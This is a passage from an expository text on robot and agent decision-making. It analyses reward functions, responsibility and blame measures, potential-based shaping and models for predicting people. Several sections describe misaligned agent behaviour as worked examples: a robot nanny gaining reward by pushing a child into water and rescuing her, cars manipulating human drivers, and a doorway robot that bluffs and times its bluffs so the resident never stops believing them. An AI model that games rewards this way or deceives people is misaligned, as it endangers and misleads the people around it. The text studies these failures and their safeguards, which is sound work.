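| In the water, rescued, in the water, rescued, in the water | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

The mean is 0.15 for one rescue and also for a rescue, a push and another rescue, so it doesn't discourage the push. The other two scores discourage it, but they also give the robot no credit for a rescue. Under both, a sequence scores 0 whether it ends with the child in the water or rescued. The robot has a reason to act only because going home without her scores −0.15.

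Yun and colleagues judge the scores against nine properties, of which these matter most here:

- *Non-recovery*: adding more states to a sequence never raises its score, so later good deeds cannot make up for harm.
- *Loss conservation*: if adding a stretch of states lowers the score, that stretch has a score of zero or less on its own.
- *Redundancy*: repeating the same stretch changes the score less than it did the time before.
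- *Decreasing benefits*: successive gains get smaller.
- *Increasing losses*: successive losses get larger.
- *Zero initialisation*: a single state scores 0.
- *Value initialisation*: a single state scores its own utility.

According to the paper, the blame and occurrence-discounted scores both satisfy non-recovery, loss conservation, decreasing benefits and zero initialisation. Only the occurrence-discounted score satisfies redundancy. Of the seven properties above, the mean satisfies only value initialisation, and none of the three scores satisfies increasing losses. (The printed formula for that last property has its inequality the wrong way round, so it actually requires successive losses to shrink.)

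No function could satisfy all nine properties, because a single state cannot score both 0 and its own utility. Redundancy is also a strange requirement for harm, because it makes a tenth push count for less than the first, even though it seems reasonable for a tenth rescue to earn less than the first.

### When more harm improves the score

Every sequence in the paper's table starts with the child in the water, so none includes a first push. The next table applies the paper's formulas and utilities to sequences that start with the child on land, in the "rescued" state. These figures are not in the paper.

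| Times pushed in and rescued | Mean | Blame | Occurrence-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.17 | −0.2 | −0.06 |

All three scores discourage the first push. After that, the blame score does not penalize further pushes, and the occurrence-discounted score rewards them, which violates non-recovery, a property the paper says it has. The mean discourages pushing here only because the child starts at +0.5. If she starts at 0, as in premise 3, one push and rescue raises the mean from 0 to (0 − 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.1, so the robot pushes.

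The scores also depend only on which states occur, not on who caused them. If the child slips in by herself and the robot pulls her out, the occurrence-discounted score is −0.2, the same as if the robot had pushed her. The robot can then raise the score to −0.15 by pushing her back in, so a formula meant to capture responsibility gives the robot a reason to endanger her after an accident it didn't cause.

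The blame score also violates non-recovery. The property has to hold for every utility function, so suppose that a rescued child has a utility of −0.01, perhaps because she is cold, while the water stays at −0.2 and abandoning her at −0.3. "In the water, home abandoned" scores −0.3 / 2 = −0.15. If the robot then returns and rescues her, which the paper's definitions allow whenever she is in the water, the extra mild harm reduces the blame, and the score rises to (−0.3 − 0.01) / 3 ≈ −0.103. If the rescue had left her well, at +0.5, the score would have stayed at −0.15, so the robot scores better if she is cold after the rescue than if she is well. This result doesn't depend on how repeats are counted, since no state occurs twice.

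Dividing by the number of bad states causes the problem. Without the division, each push lowers the score by another 0.2, and no later event can raise it. The total can then fall below −1, the paper's minimum score, but a designer could rescale it. The score becomes an ordinary sum of rewards, with −0.2 for each step the child is in the water and nothing for getting her out.

### Rewarding rescue or rewarding safety

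That repair suggests a simpler diagnosis of the original example, which is that the designer rewarded the wrong thing. The formal model assigns +0.5 to the state in which the agent "rescued the baby", and it has no state for a child who was never in danger. The reward is therefore attached to the act of rescue rather than to the child's safety, which is what people want.

Suppose instead that the robot receives +0.5 for each step a child is on land, regardless of how she got there. Over two steps, it receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for leaving her alone and −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for pushing her in and rescuing her. The robot still has a good reason to rescue a child who falls in, because it receives 0.7 less for each step she is in the water than for each step she is on land.

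This seems to be the right diagnosis of the lake example. An ordinary sum of utilities over states handles the example once the states and numbers describe the child's safety, although Yun and colleagues present it as a failure of that standard approach. Their objection is stronger when two histories contain the same states and differ only in who caused them. A designer could record the cause in the state, as with the count of interruptions earlier, but would still have to decide how much worse a push is than a slip.

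A designer may also have a practical reason to reward rescues. A robot that learns by trial and error may only rarely get a child out of the water, and a bonus for each success helps it learn which actions work. The designer then needs a way to give this bonus without giving the robot an incentive to create the danger.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that led towards the goal and wasn't penalized for the part that led away.

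A *reward cycle* is a loop of states that yields a gain each time the robot completes it. In the lake example, the robot gains by pushing someone in and then rescuing them, because the penalty for the push is smaller than the reward for the rescue. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball and so may touch it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

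Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. A move to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and the move back costs the same amount, apart from discounting. Without discounting (γ = 1), going from A to B and back earns:

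[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(B)] = 0

The same cancellation happens on a longer loop, because each potential is added once and subtracted once. With discounting, the extra rewards over an endless trajectory total −Φ(starting state) whatever the robot does, so they cannot favour one course of action over another.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle to a row of positions. The agent receives −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back yield (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat them until it has more than the goal would give it. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the move back also loses 3, so the pair yields (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no added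 reward.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding potential-based rewards never changes which policies are best. (In tasks that end, setting the potential of every final state to 0 is enough to ensure this.) They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the robot prefer a worse policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about how that task works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

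In the lake example, a designer could start with a reward of 0 on land and −0.2 in the water, then add a potential of 0 on land and −0.5 in the water. Without discounting, a rescue earns a bonus of 0.5 and a push incurs an extra penalty of 0.5. The bonus still guides the robot toward rescue as it learns, but pushing someone in and rescuing them totals −0.2, which is worse than leaving them on land. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely had added guiding rewards with no guarantee against such cycles.

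Many learning methods estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as starting those estimates higher or lower by Φ(s). The hint is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which the robot corrects from experience. A bad guess can slow learning, but it doesn't change what counts as success.

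For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot fix a reward that was wrong to begin with. If the original reward includes the +0.5 for a rescue, pushing the child in was already the best policy and remains so after shaping. The designer has to value the child's safety correctly before adding any shaping.

### Causing harm and allowing it

A robot that values safety may still knock a child into the water for some other benefit. Suppose a delivery robot meets a child on a narrow jetty. If it drives straight past, it knocks her in, which scores −0.2, but delivers the parcel on time, which scores +1, for a total of +0.8. If it waits for her to move, the parcel is late and the total is only +0.5. The robot therefore drives on, even though it gets no reward for a rescue and there is no cycle.

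Even if −0.2 is far too small a penalty, a larger one would still be the same whether the robot knocks a child in or fails to catch her. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that harming someone deliberately is worse than harming them as a side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define an agent's blame for a particular outcome by comparing what it did with what it could have done. For an action a and an alternative a′, let δ be the amount by which a makes the bad outcome more likely than a′ does, or 0 if it doesn't. The *degree of blameworthiness* of a relative to a′ is:

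δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is the alternative's cost to the agent minus the cost of the action taken, or 0 if the alternative's cost was lower. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value for any alternative. The definition includes cost because of cases like Bob's. His choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him much, because he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

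Suppose a child has fallen in and has a 90% chance of drowning if the robot does nothing, but a 10% chance if it attempts a rescue. Then δ is 0.8. If the rescue would do damage that costs the robot 3, and N is 10, doing nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56. If the rescue would cost nothing, the degree is 0.8. A robot that pushes in a safe child, giving her an 80% chance of drowning, also gets 0.8. The definition therefore assigns less blame when helping has a higher cost, but it doesn't distinguish causing harm from allowing it when the probabilities and costs are the same. Someone who thinks the push is worse has to add that judgement separately.

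Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent's own beliefs are often the wrong ones to use for judging blame. A drunk driver may sincerely think that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a side effect because he never read the warning. They would instead use the probabilities that the agent should have had. The robot nanny's plan depends on its confidence that it can get the child out. If it overestimates its ability, a calculation based on its own beliefs will assign it too little blame for the danger.

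Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that nobody deserves praise for someone's survival just because they could have shot him and didn't. They therefore compare a praiseworthy action with a *default action*, which is usually doing nothing. If a robot plans to push a child into the water and rescue her, the plan doesn't improve her chances, because doing nothing would have left her at least as safe. But if the comparison starts after the push, doing nothing means leaving her in the water, and the rescue looks admirable. A robot praised for each action separately can therefore still benefit from dangers it created, so the comparison has to start before the robot does anything.

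### What the robot intended

Blameworthiness in this sense ignores intention. In the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the person who diverted it as fully blameworthy for the one death, although the aim was to save five.

Under their separate definition, an agent roughly intends to affect an outcome if another action would be at least as good once that outcome is fixed at the value the agent's chosen action would produce. A further condition excludes outcomes that play no part in the choice.

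This separates the robot nanny from the delivery robot. If the child were going to end up in the water anyway, the nanny could collect its +0.5 by rescuing her without pushing her first, so it intends her to be in the water. The delivery robot would still drive on if the child were going to get wet either way, since driving on gets +0.8 and waiting only +0.3. It would wait only if the parcel were going to be on time regardless, so it intends the prompt delivery, and the child's fall is a side effect. Both robots made her fall certain when they could have prevented it, so their blameworthiness for it differs only by how much utility each would have lost by choosing an alternative.

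Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on which alternatives the modeller considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, or save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the effort of either rescue subtracts 1. He saves George because that gives him 10 − 1 = 9, while saving Tom and Jim would give him 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the modeller compares his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to save George, but if the comparison is with saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives include whatever society regards as the moral choice, so a designer who uses their definition needs a view of what that choice is.

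### Responsibility as a term in the utility

A designer could include such a measure in the robot's objective by multiplying its degree of blameworthiness by a weight and subtracting the result from its other utility. For the original robot nanny, pushing and rescuing the child yields +0.3, and its blameworthiness for putting her in the water is 1 if leaving her alone carries no penalty, so any weight above 0.3 stops the robot from pushing her. If another designer raises the reward for a rescue from +0.5 to +5, the weight has to be above 4.8. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh a responsibility term, as it can any other term in a sum, but it could not outweigh a prohibition on causing harm.

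In later work, *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) study how an agent with several values should choose when it anticipates how responsible it will be for what happens. They use *regret*, which is how much worse a strategy turns out than the best choice in hindsight. They show that an agent reliably minimizes its expected degree of responsibility by choosing a strategy that minimizes regret and that no other strategy dominates.

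When several agents bring about an outcome together, someone has to divide the responsibility among them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who overfish until the stock collapses. Each can justifiably say that the others would have caused the collapse without him, so their individual degrees of blame may add up to much less than the group's blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave how to divide the blame to further research.

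*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. When braking, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time and car 2 fails 60% of the time. There is no crash if at least one car stops, but neither brakes and they collide.

The method asks how likely a crash would have been if some of the cars had kept to what they did and the others had done their best to prevent it:

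| Cars that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only car 1 | 0.6 |
| Only car 2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1's failure to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if car 2 doesn't. Car 1's responsibility is the average of these increases (0.48 and 0.8), which is 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a responsibility of 0.24. This kind of average is called the *Shapley value* and comes from game theory. The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided by both braking.

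Mu and Najib also show how to compute Nash equilibria for agents that trade off responsibility against reward. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mu and Najib don't claim to have settled what responsibility is, and they leave moral responsibility aside.

Their formula assigns no responsibility for a crash to a car that brakes, even if it slides into the junction, so a penalty on responsibility gives each car a reason to brake. But the formula also assigns more responsibility to the car with better brakes, because that car could have done more to prevent the crash. If car 1's brakes were as bad as car 2's, its responsibility for not braking would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. That seems fair when judging a crash afterwards, but if the formula is part of an objective, a manufacturer or robot could reduce its responsibility by becoming less able to prevent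 harm, unless it is also held responsible for choosing worse brakes.

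## How does the robot predict people, and can it gain by steering them?

Whether a robot car and a human-driven car collide at a junction depends on what both of them do. A robot near people therefore has to predict their actions before it can score its own. The simplest way to set out the problem is an *outcome matrix*, a table that gives each party a score for every pair of actions the two could take. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, took this table from social psychology and used it to choose a robot's actions.

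### The outcome matrix

In their example, a toxic spill has injured several people. A person operates one robot by remote control, a second robot acts by itself, and each can either rescue a victim or clean up a hazard. In one version, neither achieves anything unless both choose the same task. The autonomous robot scores the number of hazards for cleaning up and half the number of victims for a rescue. The person scores the number of victims for a rescue and half the number of hazards for cleaning up. With four victims and three hazards, the matrix is:

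| | Person rescues | Person cleans up |
|---|---|---|
| Robot rescues | robot 2, person 4 | robot 0, person 0 |
| Robot cleans up | robot 0, person 0 | robot 3, person 1.5 |

If the robot chooses the action that could give it the most utility, it cleans up. A person who chooses the same way starts a rescue, and both get 0. Wagner and Arkin also tried other rules, such as choosing by the partner's utility or by the sum of both utilities. The sum is 6 for a joint rescue and 4.5 for a joint clean-up, so a robot that chooses by the sum helps with the rescue.

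In 30 simulated trials of this version, with random numbers of victims and hazards, a robot that chose its rule to suit the matrix rescued ten more victims than one that always went for its own largest number in the matrix. When the two tasks didn't depend on each other, the two robots did equally well.

Even a selfish robot would join in if it correctly predicted a rescue, because 2 is more than 0. The robot in this example made the mistake of choosing without predicting what the person would do.

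In Wagner's *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction* (2009), the robot builds the matrix using a model of each partner, which includes the actions open to that person and their outcomes. The robot starts from a model of itself, predicts what the person will do, and corrects the partner model after each encounter. When someone does something new, the robot assumes that the outcome for that person would have been the same whatever the robot had done. Wagner treats this assumption as a placeholder, but it is a poor one for cases like the spill, where the outcome depends on what both the person and the robot do.

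### Two sets of rewards

A matrix works for a single choice among a few actions, but a car and the driver next to it adjust their speed and steering continuously. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out a general formulation for such cases. At each step, both parties receive a reward that depends on the state and on both parties' actions. If r is the robot's plan (its whole sequence of actions) and h is the person's, their utilities are:

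Uᵣ(r, h) = Σ rewardᵣ(xₜ, rₜ, hₜ)

Uₕ(r, h) = Σ rewardₕ(xₜ, rₜ, hₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, and rₜ and hₜ are the robot's and the person's actions. Their reward functions may differ, and neither necessarily knows the other's.

Dragan explains that looking for a Nash equilibrium of this game rarely works. The computation is intractable, and when the rewards differ there are usually many equilibria, so the robot would not know which one the person had in mind. People also don't make everyday decisions by computing equilibria. Robots therefore use simpler models of the person, and the choice of model can change what the robot does.

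Suppose a household robot and the resident reach a doorway at the same time, with these invented utilities:

| | She keeps walking | She stops |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | robot −50, resident −50 | robot +3, resident −1 |
| Robot waits | robot +1, resident +2 | robot 0, resident 0 |

### The person as a moving obstacle

The simplest model treats the resident as a *moving obstacle*. The robot predicts her path, ĥ, and plans as if its own actions could not change it:

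r* = arg max Uᵣ(r, ĥ)

"Arg max" means the plan with the highest value. If the robot predicts that she will keep walking, going scores −50 and waiting scores +1, so it waits. Dragan says this model makes cars so cautious that they get stuck at four-way stops or never merge onto a highway. The cars' predictions leave out the possibility that another driver will make room.

### The person as a perfect collaborator

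The next model assumes that the person has the same utility function as the robot and will carry out her half of the best joint plan:

(r*, h*) = arg max Uᵣ(r, h)

The robot chooses both its own plan and the person's, as if it controlled her too. At the doorway it picks the cell with +3, so it goes and expects her to stop. But she has her own preferences and doesn't know the plan, so the robot has to watch what she does and keep replanning.

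In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested the value of replanning in an online experiment. They recruited 234 participants and analysed data from 196. Each participant worked with a simulated robot to complete five or six tasks on a map as fast as possible, and some tasks needed both of them at once. When the participant clicked on a task, an avatar travelled there along a curved path.

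The *fixed* robot made one joint plan and kept to it unless it became unworkable. The *reactive* robot replanned each time the participant reached a task, and the *predictive* robot replanned while the participant was still on the way. The predictive robot received the chosen task directly for half the participants and inferred it from the avatar's movement for the others.

| Comparison | Time saved per round | Higher rating (7-point scale) |
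|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive (inferring the task) over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive (told the task) over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

The robot that inferred the task was wrong about it 27% of the time on average, but it still did better than the reactive robot. A wrong guess does limited damage if the robot soon corrects it. The two partners also competed for the same task less often, 8.6% of the time with the inferring robot compared with 18.1% with the fixed one.

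This is good evidence that a crude model of people can be useful if the robot keeps updating its plan. The size of the gain is less certain, because Liu and colleagues chose layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, and participants could choose a task but not how to move towards it.

### The person as a short-sighted collaborator

People may share the robot's aim but not plan ahead. Dragan describes a task in which participants took an object from a robot and put it down somewhere else. A *short-sighted* person takes the object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if she then has to twist her arm or change her grip to put it down. In this model, she maximizes the shared reward for the current step only, and the robot plans around her response:

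hₜ*(rₜ) = arg max rewardᵣ(xₜ, rₜ, hₜ)

r* = arg max Uᵣ(r, h*(r))

Suppose the robot hands a woman a mug with the handle towards her. Taking the handle causes her 1 unit of discomfort now and 6 when she reaches up to the shelf, while taking the rim causes 2 now and 1 later. A perfect collaborator would take the rim, for a total of 3, but a short-sighted one would take the handle, for a total of 7. If the robot turns the mug round, her easiest grip causes 2 units now and 2 later. A robot that expects her to be short-sighted therefore turns the mug, because a total of 4 is better than 7.

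In the study, the robot likewise chose how to hold the object so that the person's easiest grip would also work well for the whole task. Dragan reports that this can guide people towards better plans, but doesn't say how much it reduced their discomfort.

### The person as a best responder

Other drivers don't share the car's aims at all. The *best-response* model gives the person a utility function of her own, and assumes that she takes the robot's plan as fixed and does what is best for her:

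h*(r) = arg max Uₕ(r, h)

r* = arg max Uᵣ(r, h*(r))

If the robot goes first at the doorway, the resident gets −1 for stopping or −50 for walking on, so she stops and the robot gets +3. If the robot waits, she walks through and it gets only +1, so it goes.

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this model to driving, estimating drivers' utility functions from how people drove. In one example, a car that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while a car that uses the best-response model merges in front because it predicts that she will brake.

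They then tested the car with people in a driving simulator. Their results suggest that the car could change what drivers did, and Dragan reports that it earned a significantly higher reward than a car that treated people as obstacles. But this was the car's reward, so the comparison doesn't show that the other drivers were better off.

The model also assumes that the person knows what the robot is about to do, but a driver looking at her phone will not brake for a car she hasn't seen.

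### People who choose imperfectly

All these models predict a single response, but people are not that consistent. The *noisily rational* model gives every option some chance, with better options more likely:

P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) / Σ exp(β × U(each option))

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. Suppose a person can take a path worth 2 to her or one worth 1:

| β | Chance of the better path | Chance of the worse path |
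|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

At β = 0 she ignores the utilities, and when β is large she almost always takes the better path. Small mistakes are more likely than large ones. If the worse path is worth −2 instead of 1, she takes it only about 2% of the time at β = 1.

The parameter β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. Doubling the two paths' utilities from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 doesn't change which path is better, but at β = 1 it raises the predicted chance that the person takes the better path from 73% to 88%. A designer who copies β from another robot without checking that both robots' utilities use the same scale is in effect choosing an arbitrary value.

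The predictions also depend on how the designer counts the options. Suppose the worse path passes a plant. If the designer lists "left of the plant" and "right of the plant" as separate options, each worth 1, the predicted chance that the person takes the better path drops from 73% to 58% at β = 1, even though nothing about the person has changed.

Even a small chance of a mistake by the resident can change the robot's choice. At the doorway, a perfectly rational resident always stops for the robot. At β = 0.05 she keeps walking about 8% of the time, so going has an expected utility of about 0.92 × 3 − 0.08 × 50 = −1.2. If the robot waits, she walks through only about half the time, so waiting has an expected utility of about +0.5. The robot therefore waits.

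### When people defy the prediction

A person who walks around a puddle the robot can't see will look irrational to the robot. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, argue that β is better understood as the robot's confidence in its model than as a trait of the person. If she keeps moving in ways that are unlikely under the model, the robot should lower β and prepare for a wider range of movements.

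The robot updates its estimate of β by Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers β = 0 and β = 3 equally likely, and she then takes the worse of the two paths above. That choice had a 50% chance under β = 0 but only a 4.7% chance under β = 3, so the probability of β = 3 falls from 50% to 0.047 / (0.5 + 0.047), or about 9%. The predicted probability that she will take the better path next time falls from 73% to 54%. If she had taken the better path, it would have risen to 80%.

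Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and let older observations gradually lose influence, so the robot could regain confidence. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that was flying through the same space. They compared the adjustable β with a fixed low value of 0.05 and a fixed high value of 10:

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three versions performed about equally well.
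- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adjustable version usually kept further away from them and also arrived sooner than the other two.
- When people walked to a goal that the drone didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adjustable version was several seconds faster.

So the extra caution did not simply make the drone slower. However, the people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and the planner assumed that they would not. The planner's estimate of risk is also optimistic. The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%, but it doesn't add up the chances along the path. Five independent moments with a 1% risk each would add up to almost 5%. Fisac and colleagues argue that the risks at successive moments are closely related, and that constant replanning lets the drone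 correct a path before it becomes dangerous.

The robot can infer from lower confidence that its model is failing, but it can't determine from β alone whether the person is avoiding a spill, pacing during a phone call or looking for her keys.

### Making people brake

The best-response model also gives the robot a way to gain at someone else's expense. At the doorway, the robot gets +3 by going and +1 by waiting, but the resident gets −1 if it goes and +2 if it waits. By going instead of waiting, the robot gains 2 and the resident loses 3. The robot uses her utility function only to predict what she will do, and her utility doesn't count toward its score.

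The planner can find such tactics by itself when it searches for the plan with the highest utility. Without being programmed to do so, Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to make her move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get another driver to go first.

The robot may also provoke people to find out about them. Dragan describes a car that edges towards another driver's lane because an attentive driver will brake and a distracted one will carry on. It chooses the plan that maximizes:

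Uᵣ(r, h*(r)) + λ × (current uncertainty − expected uncertainty afterwards)

The weight λ sets how much the information is worth. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that such probing gave much better estimates of drivers than watching them passively. But the formula has no penalty for frightening the other driver unless the car's utility already includes one.

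*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) combines probing with steering. In its simulations, a car first finds out how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, the car brakes in front of her near a gap in the next lane, and she changes lanes. Probing is informative here, because a car that only watched would assume that she wanted to go no faster than the car ahead. It may even help her find a gap, though she might have preferred a car that got out of the way.

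### Guidance and manipulation

Robots can hardly avoid influencing people. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as robot behaviour that changes a person's strategy in a way that increases the robot's long-term reward. This definition covers both turning the mug and blocking the lane, so it doesn't distinguish help from manipulation.

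One difference between the handover robot and the car that makes someone brake is who benefits. The handover robot's utility is the person's own comfort, so if it estimates that comfort correctly, she gains whenever it does. The car gains by an action that leaves the other driver worse off. That alone doesn't make the action manipulative, since somebody has to go first at a doorway or a junction. A resident could reasonably be expected to let a robot carrying urgent medicine go first.

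Deception seems a better test. People infer a robot's aims from how it moves, and Dragan describes a robot arm that uses this. When it reaches for the right-hand bottle of two, it swings further right than it needs to, so people recognize its goal sooner. The arm chooses the movement that makes an observer most confident of its true goal. If the same formula contained a false goal, the movement would mislead the observer about what the arm was reaching for.

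The doorway robot could also bluff. Suppose it edges forward as if it were about to go through, but always stops in time if she keeps walking. The bluff costs it 0.2 in wasted effort. If she stops with probability s, the robot's expected utility is:

3s + 1 × (1 − s) − 0.2 = 0.8 + 2s

Waiting is worth 1 if she then walks through, so the robot gains by bluffing whenever s is above 0.1. Stopping would be her best response if the robot really were going to go through, but here she stops only because she falsely believes it will.

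Helpful guidance can go wrong without any deception. If the resident reaches for the mug's handle because her wrist hurts, a robot that turns the handle away from her makes the mug harder for her to hold. The robot still rates this as help because its model of her comfort doesn't include her wrist pain.

### After the first few encounters

A bluff works less well once people recognize it. Suppose the resident stops 90% of the time at first, so the robot gets 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.6 from bluffing. After a few weeks she knows that the robot always gives way, so she stops only 5% of the time. Bluffing now yields 0.9, which is less than waiting. A robot with a fixed model of her would keep bluffing.

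Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) warned that influence which works now may fail once people learn to anticipate the robot. In online and in-person studies, Sagheb and colleagues (2025) reported that existing methods influenced people in the first few interactions, but that participants learned over time to avoid or ignore the robot. This adaptation can do more than reduce the robot's influence. For example, a driver whom an autonomous car has cut off several times may speed up to stop it merging again, and a car that always yields may encourage people to drive aggressively around it.

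The 2025 framework treats the person's strategy as a hidden part of the state that the robot's actions can change. The robot observes where it and the person are, but has to keep a belief about her strategy and how it will develop. It can then plan for how its action today will affect her behaviour next week.

Sagheb and colleagues tested this approach in two user studies, one with 11 people and a drone and the other with 20 people in a driving simulation. They found that it regulated influence more effectively than earlier methods over more than 25 repeated interactions. The groups were small, and the interactions were few compared with years of sharing a home or a road. Under the researchers' definition, influence must also raise the robot's reward, so successful influence can still leave the person worse off.

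This is a concern because learning is one of people's main defences against manipulation. Suppose the doorway robot bluffs only one day in four and waits on the others, so the resident still stops 70% of the time when it bluffs. It then averages (2.2 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 1.3 a day, compared with 0.9 for bluffing every day and 1 for never bluffing. A robot that plans for her adaptation can learn to limit its bluffs so that she never fully learns to ignore them. Sagheb and colleagues want robots to regulate their long-term effects on people partly to prevent harm, but the same method can also be used to manipulate people.

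### Proposed safeguards

The most direct safeguard is for the robot to count the person's utility too. If the doorway robot adds her utility with weight w, going scores 3 − w and waiting scores 1 + 2w, so it waits whenever w is above ⅔. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) describes a car whose reward combines both drivers' interests. Che and colleagues' navigation robot similarly included a term for the person's comfort.

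This discourages steering that greatly lowers people's utility, but it doesn't rule out deception. If a bluff lowers the resident's utility by only 0.1, the robot will still bluff unless her utility has a very large weight or includes a dislike of being fooled. The robot also needs a good estimate of her utility, which it usually has to infer from her behaviour.

Another option is to plan as if people never react, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does. The robot then predicts the same path for the resident whatever the robot does, so it can't plan to gain by making her stop. This makes the robot too cautious, as in the moving-obstacle model. It may still influence her by accident, for example by flying close enough to make her step aside.

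A designer could instead penalize influence itself. Sagheb and colleagues mention measures that compare what a person does with what she would have done without the robot, or with what she normally does. But penalizing every difference would also discourage the robot from turning the mug. Sagheb and colleagues object that not every change from normal behaviour is meaningful.

Making the robot's intentions clear helps against bluffs, and Che and colleagues found that people trusted a robot more when it signalled whether it would yield. But a clear signal doesn't stop the robot from acting selfishly. If it accurately signals that it will go first, the resident still has to stop.

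Some researchers train robots to influence people towards safer outcomes (including a group whose 2025 work Sagheb and colleagues cite). That seems easy to defend when it prevents a crash, but it is harder to defend when a robot could prevent a fall by blocking the kitchen doorway until the floor is dry, because the resident may prefer to take the risk and get her tea.

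## Where do the numbers come from?

Few people could say how many seconds of waiting are as bad as being disturbed while reading, but much of what they do depends on such trade-offs. A robot can infer a utility function that would explain their behaviour. When the evidence is a demonstration of a task, this is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it reverses reinforcement learning by inferring rewards from behaviour. Sadigh and colleagues used it to learn the utility functions of the drivers around their car.

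Most methods assume the same kind of weighted sum that designers write by hand, here applied to *features* φ, which are measurable aspects of a trajectory ξ such as its duration:

U(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

The designer usually still picks the features, and the robot learns only the weights.

### One update by hand

The robot starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights w. After it observes a choice, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

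P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates the right-hand side for each candidate, then divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1. P(choice | w) comes from the noisily rational model.

Suppose the resident's daughter steers the robot from the kitchen to the bedroom while her mother is reading. She can take two routes, and the robot considers two candidate weightings (all numbers invented):

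| Route | Time | Disturbance | Utility if hurried (weights −2 and −0.5) | Utility if balanced (weights −1 and −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the chair | 1 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Around by the hall | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

She takes the hall. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 27% under the hurried weights and 73% under the balanced ones. If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, the probability of the balanced weights is now:

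(0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 73%

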